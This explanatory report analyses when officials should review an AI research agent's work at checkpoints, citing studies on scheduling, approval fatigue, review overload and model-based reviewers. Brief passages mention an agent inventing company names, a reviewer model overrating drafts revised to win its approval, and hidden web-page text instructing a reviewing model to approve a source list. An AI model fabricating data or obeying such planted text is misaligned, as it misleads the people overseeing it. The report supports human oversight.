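A fault that the official catches at the checkpoint costs only 10 minutes, which saves 284. The list has a fault 20 percent of the time and the official catches 70 percent of faults, so the average gain per briefing is 0.2 × 0.7 × 284, or 39.8 minutes. Against this, the official spends 8 minutes on every review. The risk of damaging a sound list adds another 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8 minutes. In general, the checkpoint pays when

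*e*·*d*·[(1 − *m*)*F* + *mL* − *f*] > *r* + (1 − *e*)·*a*·*h*

Here the review takes 8.8 minutes per briefing and saves 39.8 on average. All of the savings come from 14 briefings in every 100, which save nearly five hours each, while the official catches nothing in the other 86. An official who judges the practice by the last few briefings could easily give it up too soon.

The two sides are equal when *e* is about 4.5 percent, so the review is worthwhile if more than about one source list in 22 has a serious fault. The next table shows how this break-even point moves when one value changes.

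| Change to the example | Break-even chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The final check finds every fault (*m* = 0) | 16% |
| A fault that nobody finds does no harm (*L* = 0) | 28% |
| A fault that nobody finds costs 6,000 minutes | 0.5% |
| The review finds half as many faults (*d* = 35%) | 9% |
| A false correction costs as much as an original fault (*h* = 294) | 11% |

The stakes matter most, because 240 of the 294 minutes lost to an average fault come from faults that nobody finds. The checkpoint is therefore valuable mainly as a second chance to find them, and less for the rework it saves. If the final check found everything, the checkpoint would only save rework, and the agent would have to make serious mistakes in about one list in six to justify the review.

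A council meeting summary that nobody will act on is close to the row with no loss, and the bus briefing is at the other end. Six thousand minutes is only 100 hours of work, which is little compared with the price of a fleet of unsuitable buses. At those stakes, the official doesn't need a precise estimate of *e*, because very few agents could be trusted to keep serious mistakes below one list in 190.

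The estimate for false corrections may be too optimistic. The figure of 20 minutes is right only if somebody soon notices the damage, but a bad correction can remain in the final draft just as an original fault can. The 5 percent could also be too low, since reviewers in *Plan-Then-Execute* often made sound plans worse.

The official should also choose *m* to fit the kind of fault the checkpoint is likely to catch. If the faults are easy to spot in both the source list and the draft, the final check would have caught most of them anyway, so the checkpoint adds less than it does on average. It adds more for faults like the misreading of "cost", which is easy to correct in a list of assumptions but very hard to spot in the finished briefing.

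Even a perfect source review can't prevent errors that the agent makes later. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for automatic checks in a chain of agents. A check takes the same resources whether or not it was needed, and it removes only errors inherited from earlier stages. Its value falls in proportion to the chance that the next stage fails independently of those errors. By that rule, if half of all drafts needed rewriting because of mistakes in the writing, a source review would be worth half as much as if none did.

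The same arithmetic can be used to decide when to stop reviewing one output. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that the source list still has a fault falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. That is above the break-even point, so a second review would be worthwhile if it had the same 70 percent chance of finding the fault. After two reviews that find nothing, the chance is about 2 percent, which is too low to justify a third. In practice, an official who missed a fault once will probably miss it again, so the time is usually better spent reviewing the next stage, where the agent may have made new mistakes.

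### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put checkpoints in a multi-step task. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

When an agent made an error, participants usually responded in the same sequence. They first checked whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then explained the mistake to the agent, which redid the work from that step.

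The researchers turned this sequence into a formula for the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*·*V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*s*)·[*D*(*s*) + *K* + *R*(*s*) + *V*(*s* − 1)]

*C* is the time it takes to confirm the result at step *j*, and *P* is the probability that the agent got every step since *i* right. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has verified step *j*.

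The sum covers the case where the result is wrong. Each step *s* between the two checkpoints has probability *Q*(*s*) of being the first bad one. If it is, the user spends *D*(*s*) inspecting the steps up to *s* and *K* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *R*(*s*) redoing the steps from *s* to *j*. The user then knows that everything before *s* is right, so the calculation continues from step *s* − 1.

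The formula is recursive because the best position for one checkpoint depends on where the later ones go. Zhou and colleagues solve it with a *dynamic programme*, which works backwards from the end of a problem. The last step always has a check. For each earlier step, the programme uses the results for later steps to compare every possible position for the next checkpoint, and keeps the quickest. This produces a table of the best next checkpoint from any verified step, so a user who has to go back after an error can look up where to check next.

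Their example has five steps. The agent gets the first two right 70 percent of the time, the third 90 percent and the last two 85 percent, and every confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Suppose the user has verified step 3. With a single check after step 5, the rest of the task takes 2.4 units on average. With an additional check after step 4, it takes 3.1, because the extra confirmation costs more than it saves. (Both figures leave out the time for explaining corrections, which the user has to spend wherever the checks are.)

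In the published solution, a user who has verified step 1 should check again at steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving the printed formula gives checks only after steps 2 and 5, so the example may depend on a detail that the formula omits. In both schedules, the unreliable early steps get a check of their own and the last two steps share one.

The researchers also varied the agent's accuracy in a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps. When the agent got 70 percent of steps right or fewer, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99 percent, the best schedule had only the final check. When the researchers made four middle steps less reliable than the rest, the best schedule had checks closer together in that stretch.

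Another simulation suggests that the number of checkpoints matters more than where they are placed. Zhou and colleagues compared their calculated schedules with randomly placed checkpoints, using 5,000 runs per setting. Random placement did badly with very few or very many checkpoints, but at the best frequency it was only slightly slower than the calculated schedule. An official who can't estimate the reliability of each stage therefore probably doesn't lose much by guessing where to put the checkpoints.

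### What 48 people gained

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice with similar content, once with only a final check and once with checkpoints. The agent made an error at the same point both times.

Tasks took an average of 264.7 seconds with only a final check and 228.9 seconds with checkpoints, a reduction of 13.5 percent. The reduction was 17.4 percent for shopping, 15.6 percent for the game and 7.5 percent for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred the final check.

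Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29 percent when the agent made the error early, and by about 2 percent when it made the error in the middle. When the error came late, they added 4.5 percent, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little left to redo. For a research agent, this favours an early first checkpoint. Zhan and colleagues' findings support this too, since most error chains in the two commercial agents they studied began in the first third of the run.

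The average saving of 13.5 percent would be smaller in ordinary use, because it comes from tasks that each contained an error. Participants also did one task without an error, so that they wouldn't always expect one, but there was no matching task to compare it with. Checkpoints can only add time to a run without errors, probably by an amount similar to the 4.5 percent for late errors. About a third of runs would have no errors at the accuracy the researchers assumed, which was between 87.5 and 93 percent per step, and a more reliable agent would have many more error-free runs.

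It is also unclear how much effort the checkpoints saved participants, who spent 78 percent of their time waiting for the agent, 13 percent confirming and 9 percent diagnosing. Checkpoints cut diagnosis time by 17 percent, or about four seconds, but increased the time spent on confirmations. Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have been time spent waiting for the agent. That saving matters to someone who watches the agent work, but the official can do other work while it searches.

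Participants still found diagnosis easier with checkpoints. Several said they felt lost when they discovered an error at the end and had to search the whole history for its cause, so the time figures may understate the benefit.

The calculation also assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong and that the user always recognises which. In the break-even rule, this means *d* is 1, while *m* and *a* are 0. Even in the first study, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, in some cases because it was debatable whether the agent had chosen the wrong hotel. The quality of a source list is also more debatable than whether the right item is in a shopping cart. Assuming a perfect final check also leaves out the main benefit of a checkpoint in the bus example, which was catching faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. The study is good evidence that early checks reduce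 rework, but it can't show how much they improve a briefing.

### How far apart

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a simpler rule for a task whose steps are all alike. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, a check costs as much as *c* steps, and the agent redoes everything since the last checkpoint if the check finds an error. With a check every *k* steps, the checks add about *c*/*k* to the cost of each step. A longer gap means that errors are more likely and that each one wastes more work, which adds about ε*k* per step. The total is lowest at roughly

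*k* = √(*c*/ε)

If an agent makes one error per hundred steps and a check takes as much work as one step, the agent should stop for a check about every ten steps. If a check takes four times as much work, the interval between checks only doubles.

The researchers tested the exact version of the rule on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps with an error rate of 4.9 percent. They counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Among the gaps between checks that they tried, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the rule had predicted. A program did the checking and never made a mistake, so the conditions were much cleaner than when a person reviews an outline.

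The rule implies that if the time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers, waiting has no advantage and checking after every step is most efficient. Reading time does grow with the amount of material, but the official also needs a fixed amount of time to put aside other work and remember where the briefing had got to. Combining reviews reduces how often the official spends that fixed time.

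Suppose each interruption takes five minutes of the official's time, not counting the reading. Reviewing the assumptions and the source list together saves one interruption. But if the agent has misread the request, its first source list is useless and the official has to read another, which might take 15 minutes. If the chance of a misreading is 20 percent, this adds three minutes on average, so combining the reviews saves an average of two minutes. Separate reviews are better if the chance is above a third, or if a second search would delay the briefing too much. The official could also ask the agent to send its assumptions and start searching without waiting for a reply.

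### Waiting and interruption

The eight-minute review time in the break-even example applies only if the official is free when the source list arrives. Suppose the list arrives at five in the afternoon and the official reads it at nine the next morning. If each hour of delay is as bad as losing five minutes of work, the wait adds 80 minutes to *r*. The break-even chance of a fault then rises from 4.5 to about 45 percent, and a review that was clearly worthwhile is no longer worth doing.

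Whether an hour's delay matters depends on the deadline, and much agent work isn't urgent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who run agents in real use and found that 66 percent of the agents were allowed minutes or longer to respond. In 15 of 20 case studies, the agent could work in the background, and some teams processed requests overnight.

Keeping an agent waiting also needn't use much computing. An agent that repeatedly checks for a reply makes another call to the language model each time, and each call uses more computing as the agent's history grows. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes an alternative in which the agent posts its question on a shared board and stops. This takes one call to post the question and one to resume, however long the person takes to reply.

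A blocking checkpoint delays the work every time, even when the official would have approved it. A non-blocking one wastes time only when the official changes the work, because the agent then has to discard what it did in the meantime. For the assumption about "cost", a 20 percent chance of an extra 15-minute reading is much better than an 80-minute wait, so the agent should continue overnight.

Gulati and colleagues measured how much work a late answer wastes. They counted an action as wasted if an agent that had the full instructions from the start never took it. In one set of simulated office tasks, the share of wasted actions was zero when the answer came 10 percent of the way through the run and 21.7 percent when it came at 90 percent. In a set of shorter tasks, it rose from 38.4 to 52.9 percent. These figures are upper limits, because an agent can still learn something useful from exploring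 the wrong option.

In those shorter tasks, late information about the goal didn't help, even though about half of the earlier actions would have been needed anyway, so wasted actions aren't the only problem with late answers. Late information did help in software repair. Agents that learned a missing detail about the goal at the 90 percent mark succeeded 71 percent of the time, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. A non-blocking question therefore seems safer when the agent can revise its work in separate pieces than when the answer affects everything. The agent could spend the night on the parts of the briefing that don't depend on "cost", such as emissions and winter range.

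Some systems for permission prompts already work this way. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the action awaiting approval and lets the agent carry on with other tasks. If the person approves, the agent resumes exactly where it stopped.

The main danger of a non-blocking checkpoint is that silence counts as approval, as with the countdown on ChatGPT's research plans. This is acceptable for collecting sources but not for a step that nobody can undo. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific research with adjustable levels of autonomy. Even at the highest level, the system waits for a person at every high-risk step and permission request. It can also detect whether anybody is there to answer, so an agent doesn't keep spending money while it waits for someone who has left.

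Agents wait longer for review when one person supervises several of them, because each review delays the agents further back in the queue. At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

Wang and colleagues modelled such a queue, with separate penalties for the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to each task. If two agents can't continue without an answer and the person is available half the time, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. When the tasks need only answers to finish, the person should answer the most urgent question first.

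The best order is less obvious when agents can also look for answers on their own. In one example in the paper, an urgent question comes first in a queue of two. When a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the urgent one should wait, because its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer alone, which would leave the person free for the other two. In simulations with three or four tasks, the average cost of a policy that accounted for these interactions was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

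An official with several briefings under way may do better to review source lists in a batch at a fixed time each day and have the agents work on other parts until then.

### Better agents and longer tasks

As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes per step, which lowers *e* for a given task. They also redo work faster, which lowers *F*. But people give better agents longer tasks, which offer more opportunities for mistakes.

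The usual measure of task length is METR's *50 percent time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Someone who always delegated tasks at this limit would see half of them fail, however capable the agent became. People probably choose easier tasks in practice, but the definition shows why a rising horizon doesn't by itself make review unnecessary.

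A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changed as the time a human would need rose from about 2 to 30 minutes, but increased steadily beyond that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months among recent models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Deciding what a briefing should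 cover also takes judgment, so a briefing may need more review than progress in coding suggests.

At the same success rate, agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the two at 80 percent. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached that rate on four-hour tasks in early 2026. In company data from later that year, agents reached it only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how task time is measured, since an expert may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers behind METR's estimates. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

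OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. So in October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks and about two-thirds of the longer ones. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegated.

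The rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 percent for communication and 58 percent for analysis, the kinds of work that are probably closest to a briefing. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

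These failure rates are above the break-even points in the bus example. Even the 21 percent failure rate for monitoring is above the 16 percent break-even point for a final check that misses nothing. But a review of sources or assumptions could have prevented only some of the failures. If it could have prevented one in ten of those on tasks of two to four hours, *e* would be about 5 percent, and the review would roughly break even at the example's stakes.

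If rework became faster and *F* fell from 90 minutes to 40, the break-even chance of a fault would rise only from 4.5 to 5 percent, because most of a checkpoint's benefit comes from catching faults that the final check would miss. With a perfect final check, the break-even chance would rise from 16 to 41 percent. Faster agents therefore weaken the case for checkpoints mainly where the final test is reliable, as it is for a small program with thorough automatic tests but not for the bus briefing.

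The square-root rule gives a similar result for long tasks. If the error rate per step fell to a quarter of what it is now, the best gap between checks would double. If tasks also became four times as long, each task would need twice as many checks as it does now, but half as many per step.

The official can adjust the number of reviews as evidence about the agent accumulates. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's success rate on published tests and updating it with each new result. Suppose the official starts with an estimate of two faulty source lists in ten and counts each new list as one more observation. The estimate falls below 16 percent after three sound lists in a row, but falls below 4.5 percent only after 35. A short run of good work can therefore justify dropping a review that only saves rework, but the official needs a long record on the same kind of task before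 dropping one that guards against a serious mistake.

That record counts a list as sound whenever nobody noticed a fault, so the estimate is probably too low. It also stops growing once the official stops reviewing. Reviewing a random list now and then would keep it up to date, and the official should return to regular reviews when a new model replaces the one the record covers.

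## What reviewers miss, and review by another model

In the break-even example, the official found 70 percent of the serious faults in a source list. An official who approves every list after a glance would find almost none, but their approval records would look much the same because most lists are sound and both officials would approve those.

Reliable agents encourage this habit. If the last fifteen source lists were sound, reading the sixteenth closely feels like a waste of time, especially if it's the tenth request that day. Fluent writing strengthens the habit. "I took battery prices from a peer-reviewed study published in 2019" sounds careful, and the official has to count to notice that the prices are seven years old.

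Reviewers also miss problems because they lack subject knowledge, which more attention doesn't fix. An official who has never seen a bus depot can study the outline for an hour without noticing that it lacks a section on charging. Fewer review requests would help a bored official, but this one needs a colleague from the transit authority.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much knowledge of the task matters. It analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. Novices reached a verified success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the success rates were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts.

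Part of this gap comes from the method, since the model counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise. But people in software occupations succeeded only slightly more often than everyone else, in about 30 percent of sessions compared with about 26 percent. An official who knows buses but not AI may therefore be a good reviewer of the bus briefing.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

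Many users turn the prompts off as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. At 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

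Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may also have increased partly because an agent that doesn't stop for approval works longer in each turn, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions are also not typical of those who start. And the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors passed without an interruption.

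Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), which is what a reviewer does at a checkpoint. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These figures come from one company's product, mostly from software work, and a model classified the reasons for interrupting.

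Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. To test whether they are, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

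Anthropic published this test to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so people probably do better with their own files. The decline within a session is harder to explain away, because the conditions were the same throughout.

These numbers describe permission prompts and shouldn't be applied directly to reviews of content. A prompt shows one command in the middle of other work, perhaps for the hundredth time that day, while a plan arrives once and sets out what the agent will do. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests, so they evidently read many of the plans. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, and the rate doesn't show whether users rejected the faulty plans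 or the sound ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most participants trusted flawed plans. Still, the contrast suggests that people give more thought to a checkpoint that is rare and substantial. If an agent sent the official fifty small checkpoints a day, the official would probably give them as little thought as permission prompts.

### More work than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program.

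The company roughly reached its target. But pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
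| Automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers could do only a fixed amount of careful review and approved the extra work with just a click. Some of these approvals surely followed a careful reading, but it is hard to see why careful readers would have found so much less to comment on.

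AI-written changes also took more effort to review. They took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to approval than comparable changes, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code, though He and colleagues found no increase.

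The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of quick follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. In open-source projects by AI developers, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit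 a great deal. An official with ten agents at work could likewise submit a lot of work that goes unreviewed.

### Agent Laboratory

In an early test of human feedback at each stage of a research task, outside reviewers preferred the papers written with feedback, but the people who gave it were less satisfied than readers of papers written without it.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a machine learning research idea, reviews the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a paper. In autonomous mode, the system moves through these stages without stopping. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews the work at the end of each stage, then either lets the system continue or gives it notes and has it repeat the stage. For instance, if the literature review omitted an important paper, the researcher could tell the system to include it.

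In the autonomous runs, the system wrote 15 papers, using each of three OpenAI models to write one paper on each of five questions. Ten doctoral students rated three papers each. In co-pilot mode, each researcher guided two papers, one on a topic of their choice and one on a question from the list. The co-pilot runs mostly used o1-mini, so the table also gives the ratings for o1-mini's autonomous papers.

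| Rating | Autonomous | Guided | Who rated the guided papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 4.38 | Outside reviewers |
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 4.13 | The guides |
| Experiment quality, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.38 | The guides |
| Report quality, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.13 | The guides |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.75 | The guides |

Outside reviewers saw the biggest improvements in technical quality and soundness, and almost none in significance or contribution to the field. Even the guided papers scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

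Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the guides' low ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the guides had in mind. The two groups also used different standards, because the students judged the finished paper as it was, while the guides compared it with the paper they wanted. The papers may therefore still have improved, but the guides' disappointment also suggests that their notes often had less effect than they hoped. In the bus briefing, for example, the official might ask for coverage of depot charging and get only one paragraph about it.

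The experiment was very small, probably with only four guides and eight papers. The guides' average ratings for each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, and 75 percent of the guides answered an optional question, which suggests those numbers. With so few papers, one or two good ones could easily produce a gain of 0.58 points. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones probably follow notes better. The result is encouraging for review at each stage, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

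### Steering a research agent while it runs

Later systems let people see more of the work and intervene at any time. Before building *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) watched eight frequent users of deep research products. The users struggled to tell what the agent was doing, change its direction during a run and trace a conclusion back to its evidence. One said they had noticed the agent going off course but had no way to correct it.

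The new system shows the agent's actions as a graph, links each result to the information behind it, and has a stop button. In the paper's worked example, a user wants details of the founders of certain start-ups and notices that many company pages don't exist. She compares the names with the original list, finds that the agent invented them, and tells it to follow the list. If she had read only the finished report, she might have assumed that the missing companies just didn't have websites.

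Fifteen frequent users tried the system and rated it on a five-point scale: 4.80 for making the process visible, 4.40 for steering, 4.27 for finding their way around the material and 4.47 for the final result. They did not compare it with another system on the same tasks, and the study measured satisfaction, not accuracy. One participant said that trust built up during the work made them confident that the report was truthful. This is encouraging, but also worrying because following an agent's work can increase trust even if the person has checked very little of it.

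*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar system, Deep Cognition, with other deep research systems. Users rated it 29.2 percent above the strongest rival for detailed interaction and 20.7 percent above for ease of interruption, but only 8.8 percent above for whether the results were worth the effort. On difficult research problems, it scored 31.8 to 50 percentage points higher than its rivals. Some of that gain may come from the knowledge people contributed while steering. That is a good reason to involve an expert, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's errors an expert would catch.

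### How a second model reviews the work

A second model can read every source in full and doesn't get bored. For the bus briefing, its review might go as follows.

1. The official gives the reviewing model the original request, the corrected meaning of "cost", the source list and the exit criteria. The model can also open the sources. It doesn't see the first agent's explanation of why the list is good, since a persuasive explanation could sway it.
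2. For each criterion, the model returns "met", "not met" or "can't tell", with the passage that supports its verdict. "The list has running costs from only one city, and the criterion asks for two" is a usable finding. "The sources could be stronger" is not.
3. The first agent fixes whatever a script can confirm, such as a dead link. The official receives the other failures, everything marked "can't tell" and a few randomly chosen items that passed.

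The random items are there because the official would otherwise never see an error that the reviewing model missed.

Claude Code's auto mode divides the work of approving actions in a similar way. A model checks each action and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action. In the test with 1,053 testers, this check caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after improvements.

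Anthropic published no false-alarm rate with these figures, so it is hard to know how much work the check would leave for a person. Suppose a model reviews 100 citations for the bus briefing, 10 of them faulty. If it flags 80 percent of the faulty citations and 10 percent of the sound ones, the official receives 17 warnings, of which 8 are right. If a better agent makes only 2 faulty citations, the official receives about 11 warnings, of which fewer than 2 are right. The official might soon learn to dismiss them, just as people learn to approve prompts. False alarms were also common in the search for invented references, where manual checks confirmed only a tenth of the flagged papers.

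In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The results aren't evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes, although reviewers with the most changes may also be the most likely to use AI.

### Errors that both reviewers share

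If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults and their errors are independent, 4 percent of faults get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, that share could be as high as 20 percent.

In Anthropic's test, even human testers and a model missed many of the same dangerous commands. The model's automatic check blocked 937 commands, and the testers caught 137 of those, or about 15 percent. Of the 116 that the check missed, the testers caught only 6, or about 5 percent. Together they caught 943 of the 1,053, hardly more than the check caught alone. Six is a small number, but it seems that the commands that looked harmless to the model also tended to look harmless to people.

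Two language models probably have more in common with each other than either has with a person. A second model could easily take "cost" to mean purchase price and approve the source list because it contains plenty of prices. A model from another company may help, but it could still read the word the same way. It is more dependable to give the reviewer information the first agent lacked, such as the official's own list of the evidence that would settle the question. In *From Spark to Fire*, a reviewer agent without such information did not always stop the planted notice.

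Agent Laboratory shows that a model reviewer can overrate papers written by AI. Schmidgall and colleagues had a model score papers their system wrote autonomously, using NeurIPS standards. On 500 real conference papers, this type of reviewer had been about as accurate as people, at 65 percent compared with 66. On Agent Laboratory's own papers, it gave an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave 3.8. It also ranked the three models that wrote the papers in the opposite order from the human reviewers.

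One likely reason is that the system had used the same kind of reviewer to score drafts while it revised them. Revising a paper until a reviewer approves it makes that approval much less informative. If the bus agent can resubmit its source list until a model approves it, the official should have a different reviewer make the final check.

A web page on the source list could also contain hidden text that instructs a reviewing model to approve it. People don't share this weakness, and no known defence fully prevents such attacks.

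### Whether people still need to review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human inspection for most changes, because they can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team faster and more cheaply than people can. He thinks the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, is the worst arrangement, because people can't keep up with the volume and approve whatever looks right. The review then delays the work without protecting the organisation.

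The evidence from the company with the doubled target supports the second argument quite well, because most of the extra approvals there were silent. The evidence from the permission prompts supports it too.

The first argument is weaker. Monperrus offers no new data and relies heavily on benchmarks in which agents repair known faults in software, which is different from noticing unknown faults in someone else's work. He acknowledges that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to write, and he recommends several independent reviewers, some based on different models, that must agree before a change goes through. Their agreement helps only to the extent that they miss different things, which he doesn't measure. He and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from similar facts and advise companies to plan review capacity, decide in advance which changes can go through without human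 review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads.

The two positions are closer than the title suggests. Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, major design decisions and cases where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The meaning of "cost" is such a requirement, because only the official knows it. His argument is therefore a fairly good case for letting a model check the twenty sources, but a poor one for letting it approve the assumptions.

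### Short packets, specific questions and seeded faults

If people can carefully review only a limited amount, the agent should send them less material. For the source list, the agent could send the official one page with the four sources that matter most, the passages it relied on and the model reviewer's unresolved findings, and provide the full list on request. The agent or the reviewing model might leave out something important, so the official should occasionally read everything.

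The question in a packet should be like Fagan's exit criteria, in that the official can't answer it without reading the packet. For example, the official can't answer "Which source gives the buses' range in winter, and is it enough for our longest route?" without finding the transit authority's report and looking at the number. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these experiments compared different wordings. But a participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* left flawed plans alone because they looked fine, and that is harder to do when the question is about a specific detail.

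The official can measure what share of errors they catch by having a colleague plant some on purpose, known as *seeded faults*. The colleague might change the date of a study, remove the only source on charging or attach a passage that doesn't support its claim. Anthropic's dangerous command was a seeded fault, and it tested whether reviewers would catch an error, which the 97 percent approval rate could not show. The colleague should record every seeded fault and remove them all after the review, or one could end up in the briefing.

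Suppose the official finds 7 of 10 seeded faults and, in the same lists, 14 real ones. If the real faults are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones, there were about 20 of them, and about 6 remain. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, because the true detection rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 seeds, so a department would do better to pool the results of several officials. Even a rough estimate can be useful, because if the official found 14 percent of faults instead of 70, the source review would break even only when nearly a quarter of the lists had a serious fault.

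The same seeds can test whether the reviewing model catches errors, and lists that a person has carefully confirmed as sound can show how often it raises false alarms. The colleague should choose seeds that resemble the agent's actual mistakes. A model that finds every altered date may still approve a list with no running costs, so some of the seeds should be omissions.
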